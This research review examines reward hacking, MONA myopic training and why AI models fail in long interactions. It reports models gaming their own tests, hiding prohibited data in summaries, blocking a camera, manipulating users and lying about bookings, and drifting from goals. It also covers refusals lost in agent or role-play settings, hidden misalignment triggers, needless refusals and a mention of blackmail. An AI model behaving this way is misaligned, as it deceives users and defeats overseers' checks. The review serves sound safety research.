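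Reward hacking is behavior that scores well but that the system's designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps to get the high return. They consider multi-step hacks harder to catch, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones and lead to situations that people don't understand.

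Their example of a strategy that people did not understand is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. Go has a perfect scoring rule, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. When the score only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and overseers may be unable to tell which.

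### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action at step $h$ is the one that maximizes

$$r(s_h,a_h)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=h+1}^{H}\gamma^{\,k-h}\,r(s_k,a_k)\Big],$$

which is the immediate reward plus the expected rewards from all later steps. Myopic optimization drops the second part and maximizes only

$$r(s_h,a_h).$$

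This is the same as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. An agent trained this way gets no credit for useful preparation, such as reading a file before editing it. MONA therefore adds an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

$$r^{I}(s_h,a_h)+r^{A}(s_h,a_h).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer judges the action without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

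Suppose a hack scores 0.5 on the first step of a two-step task and 1.0 on the second, while honest work scores 0.6 and then 0.7. The hack earns more total reward, 1.5 to 1.3. Myopic training compares only the first-step scores, so it favors honest work, and the agent never reaches the situation where it could score 1.0. Even a modest weight $\gamma$ on the second step's reward can reverse this, because the hack scores higher whenever $0.5+\gamma>0.6+0.7\gamma$, or $\gamma>1/3$.

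The overseer in this example only has to score the hack's first step slightly lower than the honest alternative, without recognizing the hack. If it scored both first steps at 0.6, myopic training would not favor either one.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could set directly to get a higher score. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action at step $h$ has an incentive to control the states and rewards at that step and every later step of the episode. With MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, because later states and rewards don't appear in the objective.

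The theorem does not rule out deception, because the agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer. The agent may also carry out a multi-step hack for reasons unrelated to this training, such as having learned the behavior earlier.

### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In the main experiment with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases for a problem, and another model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the possible inputs. It then wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues compared two training methods that used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests.

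Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial. It might test a counting function only on an empty list, then write a program that always returns zero. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, the model scored lower in training but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times. This was not a realistic way to train a coding agent, because they told the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it was too good at these problems to leave much room for improvement.

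In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA had not produced trivial tests too, since these were also correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. His team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that a short horizon works when the overseer has at least a weak preference against the first step of a hack, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.5.

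Both methods scored each step separately, so step-by-step scoring did not prevent the hack by itself. Lindner told Filan that researchers once used "process supervision" for something close to MONA, but that the term now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing the sum of those rewards. A developer can therefore judge every action and still train over a long horizon.

In a second task, about loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to hide prohibited information in its own summaries, while MONA did not.

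The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can collect the reward twice by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. This setup let Farquhar and colleagues vary the horizon. With accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended at a horizon of one step, while longer horizons led it to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

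Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused this grid to test approval from an imperfect, learned overseer. He trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares his best run with results from the data released with the original experiment. All the agents were neural networks.

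| Training | Episodes with hacking (%) | Episodes with intended behavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The zero in the last row isn't very reassuring, because an agent that usually fails to get one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. We don't yet know whether learned approval would stay safe once the agent became competent.

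### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what the action achieves. In the two-step example, an overseer who added the expected second score to the first would again prefer the hack, 1.5 to 1.3.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan task. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, and used the quality of that decision as approval for the summary. The agent learned to reveal the applicant's nationality through its tone, and the frozen model detected it. The optimization was still myopic, but the approval had reintroduced the later reward.

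They describe a range of ways to construct approval, from safer to riskier. An overseer could approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, which is very safe but limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful a step is to an agent that continues the work, without seeing what the agent does next. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans, but traders might foresee that a hack will score well and bet on it without telling anyone it is a hack. At the riskiest end, the overseer lets the task run, observes the final reward and uses that as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

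*Scheming AIs* argues that if an overseer could predict outcomes perfectly, scoring an action immediately would change the model in the same way as waiting for the outcome. Developers could therefore train a model to optimize for the distant future even if every reward came right after the action.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a person scores the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. The person correctly expects the book to sell well but doesn't realize that it will be propaganda for AI. Their approval rewards the first step of a long-term manipulation. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could earn the highest score even under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the first steps of a hack usually look odd to people and so score lower than ordinary work.

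On this account, the most dangerous overseer can foresee that a plan will succeed but not how. Lindner thinks such overseers are rare. Filan was less sure, and gave the example of an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a goal. A person might foresee that this will achieve the goal without being able to foresee the methods. The two-step experiments provide little evidence about such cases.

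### Where an episode ends in practice

Developers who choose a short horizon also have to make sure that training doesn't reward the model for effects beyond it. *Scheming AIs* warns that the incentive may extend past the point where developers say an episode ends. A training run from January to July cannot penalize a model for ignoring what happens in August, because no update depends on August. Within the run, however, the incentive may extend from one day or conversation to the next.

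*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the simple test that produced the Q-learning result mentioned earlier. In each round, an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
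| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains an agent half a point in the current round and loses it a full point in the next. An agent that maximizes only its current-round reward should therefore defect. With the discount factor set to zero, agents trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did defect.

The next experiment added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still gave no weight to future rewards, but selection between agents favored those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

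Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs, even without any selection between agents. It estimates the average reward for each action. If the previous action were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But when an agent usually repeats its previous action, most of its defections follow defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. Its estimates can then favor cooperation, even though defecting earns more within a single round.

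Language-model training is closer to the policy-gradient method that passed the test. But developers also choose between versions of a model, which can act like the selection between agents. A company could reward only single replies and then release whichever version kept users coming back for months, which would favor versions whose replies built up dependence. According to *Scheming AIs*, such selection may be much weaker than the direct pressure of training, but it would still extend beyond the horizon the developers had chosen.

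Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent would benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests, though cooperation still reached 20 percent in some settings. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training had.

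Even a correctly enforced horizon doesn't guarantee that the model will learn only short-term goals. In an example from *Scheming AIs*, a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes but learns the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal earns just as much reward in training. Developers can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalize it for waiting. But a model that understands it is in training might take the coins now just to keep training from changing its longer-term goal.

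The same limit applies to bad behavior that a model learns in pretraining. For example, a shorter horizon would not have filled the gap in safety training that Kutasov and colleagues blame for Claude 4's blackmail.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Companies have a commercial reason to train on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which are free and reflect what users like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rated harmful replies highly. Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all scenarios, but within a few rounds it was reliably harmful.

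In one scenario close to the two-step example, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the model's later messages. The model learned to play down the risks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

Most of the harmful behavior the model learned did not require a long horizon, however. Two of the four scenarios had only one turn. In one of these, the model encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or violence, and in the other it agreed with extreme political views. In a two-turn scenario, it told users that a failed booking had succeeded, which earned a good rating immediately. MONA would not stop any of these behaviors if the same users provided the approval. When Williams and colleagues tried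 horizons of up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to become more dangerous as methods improve, though their results don't yet support that expectation.

The harm was also hard to detect and correct. When only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but led to a subtler fault: the model began talking users out of booking at all.

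A follow-up paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), trained 11 models on adapted versions of three of these scenarios. In each scenario, half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the paper measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users. This gap was smaller for larger models in the therapy scenario (correlation with size −0.84), but larger when they gave advice about a first harmful act (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72). The paper traced the reversal to features such as the role given to the model and whether it had to infer a user's vulnerability from their writing.

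The way training selects replies also seemed to matter. Williams and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations out of 160, so even a rare harmful reply could have a large influence. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces behavior the model already shows fairly often. They argue that this lets the original safety training act as a buffer. Horizon length is therefore only one of several things that determine whether a model learns to exploit its users.

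*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models in commercial use, describes problems with models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictors favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to rate replies at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries, which encouraged flattery. The team did not use these predictors as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

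A model can neglect clarifying questions when each reply is rewarded only for its own rating. MONA would address this by asking an overseer whether a question is likely to help, instead of waiting for a rating. The flattery occurs within a single step, so a shorter horizon can't fix it.

### What a short horizon costs

For the systems of the time, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to start with better monitoring rather than MONA, because they expected people to notice most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware, and a basic scan of its outgoing code catches it. They worry that if developers then train a more capable agent against that scan, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scan misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic,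 which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

The MONA paper predicts that the method will become necessary when developers can no longer count on detecting or correcting important hacks. OpenAI's tests missed failures in its long-running internal model, which suggests that detection is already becoming harder, although OpenAI noticed the failures once staff were using the model.

The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, and AlphaGo's famous move might have been one of them. Lindner told Filan that MONA could still produce agents well beyond human ability, because people can often recognize a good idea they would not have had themselves. He finds research proposals, for example, much easier to judge than to write. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that amateur.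 Such an experiment would give a much better idea of how much this limits the agent than the existing tests, which favored MONA because the ordinary reward was deliberately faulty. Lindner also said that his team had hoped to demonstrate the method in more realistic settings but had not managed to.

Developers can reduce this drawback by making each step longer. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for, say, an hour instead of a day, and then judging whether its approach is good. He would make the step as long as possible without letting the model cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo within it. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good strategies, but also to find hacks within the step. In the programming task, the model sometimes cheated within the second step by writing a program that only listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged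 this with a penalty for long programs.

Chatbots are usually trained with a short horizon already, on human ratings of single replies, and Lindner described this practice as nearly MONA. The proposal matters more for agents, which developers increasingly reward for the result of a whole task.

### Long histories with a short horizon

A short rewarded horizon doesn't require short training examples, since a model's input can include a hundred earlier steps while the reward covers only its next action. Developers can also fine-tune a model on complete trajectories without rewarding it for later outcomes. But if they kept only the trajectories that ended with a high score, they would also favor any early hacks that had produced the score.

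An overseer with the full history would give the office agent's unauthorized email at step 40 a low score. The cleared backlog at step 45 could not make up for that score, because it comes after the rewarded horizon. With a single reward at the end, a judge who liked the result and overlooked the email would have reinforced the email along with the bookkeeping. The drawback of the short horizon is that somebody has to judge all 45 steps, each with its history, and know enough about the work to tell which ones are useful.

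## Whether length itself causes the failures

Models fail more often in long interactions partly because more turns give them more chances to fail. People who favor training on whole dialogues or trajectories assume that something about a long interaction also makes a model less safe. The failures that extra chances don't explain have four candidate causes, and only some of these are reasons to train on long examples.

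A model's own earlier replies may lead it into situations that its training never covered. Instructions given at the start may lose influence as more text follows them. The model's character may drift over the conversation. Tools, formatting or subject matter may also make the situation look unlike safety training. In that last case, the model would fail just as readily on the first turn.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would help |
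|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations of the model's own making | Replacing its flawed replies with good ones restores safety at the same length | Training on histories that the model produced itself |
| Fading instructions | Early rules fail as text accumulates, and repeating them restores obedience | Training on long inputs, or reminders during use |
| Drifting character | The same message gets a worse answer after some conversations than after others | Training on those conversations, or holding the character steady |
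| A setting unlike safety training | Failures begin on the first turn, once the tools or format change | Training in more varied settings, possibly with short examples |

Long interactions usually combine all of these. By step 40, the office agent has written dozens of messages, the manager's rule is far back in the record, and most of the recent text is ledgers and tool results. Any of the explanations in the table could therefore account for its unauthorized email.

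### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies a teacher's actions. Lambert notes that the learner's errors can compound because it trains on the teacher's histories but later has to continue from its own.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on how much this can cost. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the teacher's histories, and no step costs more than 1. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result, the expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

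$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{teacher})+\epsilon T^2.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The learner makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never finds its way back, it loses that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1).$$

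With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, this expected loss is about 4.9, and the bound is 10. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.1.

Training on the learner's own histories can bring the cost down towards that lower figure. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, the learner acts, the teacher marks what it would have done in each situation that arose, and the learner trains on everything collected so far. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own histories, the bound becomes

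$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{teacher})+u\,\epsilon T,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. When the teacher can put things right at once, $u$ is about 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.1. When a mistake is beyond repair, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the bound is back at 10. A chatbot that gave a careless answer at turn 2 can still change course at turn 3, but an agent can't recall an email.

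The quadratic figure is therefore a worst case. It requires that the learner never recover from a single error, and a language model has usually read enough bad conversations in pretraining to have some idea of how to recover from one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the growth also depends on how the learner trains. They studied learners that, like fine-tuned language models, train with the logarithmic loss and apply the same parameters at every step. For these learners, the number of demonstrations that plain copying needs grows only linearly with the number of steps if the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation. If the teacher chooses partly at random, quadratic growth is still possible unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. They also proved that practice on the learner's own histories can't improve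 on plain copying without further assumptions. So the theory doesn't establish that dialogue training must be on-policy.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating this cause with an arithmetic experiment in which models had to keep a running total. The prompt paired five-letter words with numbers, and each turn named one word whose number the model had to add to the total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

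Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect on them. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 in both large and small models, even though the number of turns stayed the same. They call this effect self-conditioning, in which the model continues the pattern in its own earlier answers.

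Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to prioritize solving the task over continuing the text, or that they worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. Most leading models now reason before answering, so this cause may now be considerably weaker. But a model may not recognize its own unsafe reply as a mistake as easily as it recognizes and corrects a wrong sum. The STAR experiments offer a small parallel from safety, since inserting a refusal into the dialogue made the model less likely to comply with the last request.

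### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective in its instructions. In a 2025 technical report, Arike, Donoway and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In the hardest version, the agent's goal was to minimize carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps and then notice when to switch back. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, and even after more than 90,000 tokens its only failure was not selling some of the polluting stocks it already held.

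To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell substantially in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions explained little. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense strings, drift rose with the number of those replies. The agents seemed to copy whatever pattern the record contained. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

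*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. For 30 steps, the agents received news and emails urging them to give up profit for lower emissions, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini held to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the versions of the experiment.

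The record was the same length whichever agent had written it, so its contents must have made the difference. Forgetting the instructions is also a poor explanation. When the system prompt and a user's message gave opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models most easily led astray by a bad record.

In these takeovers, the bad decisions were another model's, but a model's own past actions can influence it in the same way. In a further test, agents pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers edited the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit without reasoning, but usually switched with reasoning. Fifteen steps is short for current agents, so this kind of failure does not require a long interaction.

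### Instructions that lose influence

A language model weighs the parts of its input through a mechanism called attention, and a rule near the beginning shares that attention with everything that follows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The earlier researchers attributed this to decaying attention.

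*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) examined which rules models stop following first. Twelve models worked through a scripted software fault. At turn 2, each model read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report that tested all eight rules.

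Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 but only 33 percent at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Of the four models with detailed results, three showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements, while the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost every instruction throughout. A developer who checked only for the required items would have missed the decline. Many safety rules are prohibitions, including the manager's rule about emailing customers.

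Gamage's explanation is that accumulated text pushes the rules out of effective attention. But the asymmetry between requirements and prohibitions could also come from the copying that Sinha and colleagues observed. Each time the model obeys a requirement, its reply becomes an example it can copy later. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such example, while a single violation leaves an example of the wrong behavior. Gamage did not rewrite the earlier replies, so the results fit either explanation.

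It does separate turns, tokens and tools, which few other studies do. Some runs had only the three tools needed for the job. Others added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, and a third set instead added 20 slightly longer neutral definitions. Across the trials, the number of tokens predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. In the two models that received the neutral definitions, however, the subject matter of the cloud tools accounted for 62 to 100 percent of their effect, and volume for the rest. That fits poorly with simple dilution and suggests that the extra tools changed how the models interpreted their situation. The effect in those two models was modest, at 13 and 7 percentage points, and neither was among the three that showed the split.

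Repeating the rules restored obedience without retraining, which is consistent with the models having lost track of them. But reminders also work in short exchanges. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models a formatting rule and a demanding task in a single message, and compliance fell by 2 to 21 percent. A more prominent reminder restored it to 90 to 100 percent. Competing demands can evidently make models break a rule within one turn, and long tasks may contain more of these demands. All these rules concerned style. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points works like a ban on revealing passwords, but developers train models to protect passwords, not to avoid bullet points, so the safety rule may well last longer.

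*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still refuse harmful agent tasks when up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens or passages of fiction, are added before or after the task description. Refusal rates changed differently across models, whereas they should have fallen in all of them if length alone eroded safety. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80 percent and fell to 10 percent according to the abstract, or by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks at every length tested.

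The models also got worse at harmless tasks. Grok's score fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80 to 40 percent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals had nothing to do with safety. Both models did better when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the work. Distance from the instructions therefore matters at these extreme lengths, but it doesn't consistently raise or lower refusal rates. OpenAI reports that training a long-running model to remember its instructions kept it aligned for longer, which is some evidence that the fading influence of instructions matters in real agents too.

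### Drifting character

A chatbot's usual manner is one of many characters a language model can play, and a long conversation might draw the model into another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this shift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and recorded its internal activity. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from the model's activity when it answered as its ordinary self. The result is a direction called the assistant axis, and a model's position on it indicates how far the model has moved from its default character.

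The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it when the user was in emotional difficulty or wanted to discuss whether AI systems are aware of themselves. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, although no user was attempting a jailbreak.

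When models were assigned a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, those that had moved further from their default character gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon was more harmful. Lu and colleagues also tried "activation capping", which pushes a model's internal activity back whenever it falls below a normal level on the axis. It cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. In a case study, capping also reduced the harm in a conversation where Llama had begun encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

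The measurements mostly don't show the gradual slide that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said, and less on its previous position. If so, a single distressed message could be nearly as risky at turn 1 as at turn 15, and developers could train on it in a short example.

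The analysis isn't a clean test of whether length itself causes the failures, because the user's messages respond to the conversation and become more intense as it goes on. Differences between topics may also account for much of the correlation, since people write differently about code and grief. A better test would send the same message after different histories.

Two other studies are evidence against a steady decline as conversations get longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared a model's predictions with those of a reference at each turn, and the gap between them did not grow without limit. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models given a persona refused more often in dialogues directed at the persona than in dialogues about a task. The differences between the two kinds of dialogue remained when both had the same number of tokens.

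### Settings unlike safety training

The clearest evidence that a setting can affect refusals without added length comes from giving a model the same request in two formats. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that a model refused 58 percent of harmful requests in chatbot format and 3 percent in agent format. The model still had some ability to recognize harm in agent format, where a score based on its internal refusal signal ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 83 percent of the time.

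*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. This fits Anthropic's finding that unused tool definitions in training made its models safer as agents. But the size of the effect varies widely. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that read images, tools raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent.

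Extra steps alone may change little. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran the same safety tests through different programs built around a model. Answers were safe 75.9 percent of the time when given directly, 75.1 percent after a loop of reasoning and action, and 75.0 percent from a group of cooperating agents. Only a program that divided each question among several workers did noticeably worse, at 68.6 percent. That program also hid the answer options of multiple-choice questions from the workers, so part of the drop may come from the test's format.

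These comparisons don't explain how a model's behavior comes to depend on the setting. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created such a dependence on purpose. They built on emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can start behaving badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Developers might hope to prevent this by mixing in good data, and in real training, bad examples are nearly always a small part of the data.

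Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the questions both on their own and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
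|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In the table, the share of misaligned answers without the code-like format never exceeded 0.4 percent for GPT-4o or 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training data. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have passed all these models. In the code-like format, even training data with 5 percent insecure code produced some misaligned answers.

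The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

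Training on good data afterwards helped much more than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the code-like format, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41 percent. That was still about ten times the rate without the format, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Later chat training therefore nearly removed the effect on this test.

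Developers sometimes use a different remedy, inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behavior appropriate, hoping the model will not behave that way without the instruction. GPT-4.1 behaved much better under ordinary conditions when it was trained on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. But innocent system prompts, such as one that called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought the misaligned answers back.

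On-policy data weakened such triggers in some models. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the exact training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 percent if another model had. Similar instructions triggered no misaligned answers after the on-policy training. On-policy data also weakened the triggers in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Training on written reasoning as well as answers weakened them too.

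Every test question was a single message with no history, so length can't have played any part. The main limitation is that the researchers tied bad behavior to a cue, whereas the worry about safety training is that it ties good behavior to one. There is a hint that this happens too, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name. As an agent works, its record fills up with code and tool results. A model that responds to such cues could therefore seem to become less safe with length when it is actually responding to the code and tool results.

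Ordinary training data can create the same kind of dependence by accident. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behavior and each with its own patterns of wording and format. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models often learn to respond to those patterns. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

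An automated search found such cases. Four of the seven models tested needlessly refused all 75 of the final prompts, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 1 percent of them. These figures measure how easily such a search finds failures, and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them.

To trace the causes, Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose training data is public. The model tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one programming dataset. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples rejected questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model had learned to reject questions in that form. It rejected true facts less often when the researchers retrained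 it without those examples, or with added questions in the same form about true inventions.

If 250 examples among 940,000 can teach a model to respond to the form of a question, a safety dataset of only short chats could teach it that refusals belong in short chats. Murray and colleagues tested only single turns, so they did not check this. Their remedy is to show the good behavior in several formats and include examples of when it doesn't apply. Long dialogues would be one such format.

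### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would vary length, tools, format and content independently. Researchers could give a model one standing rule, let it work through conversations of 40 turns, and test it with one harmful request. At turns 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, they would copy the conversation and add the request to the end of the copy, so the test would not affect later turns. They would repeat this with no tools, with tools the model never needs, and with tools in use; in plain prose and in a code-like format; and after clean and flawed histories, for a total of 60 combinations.

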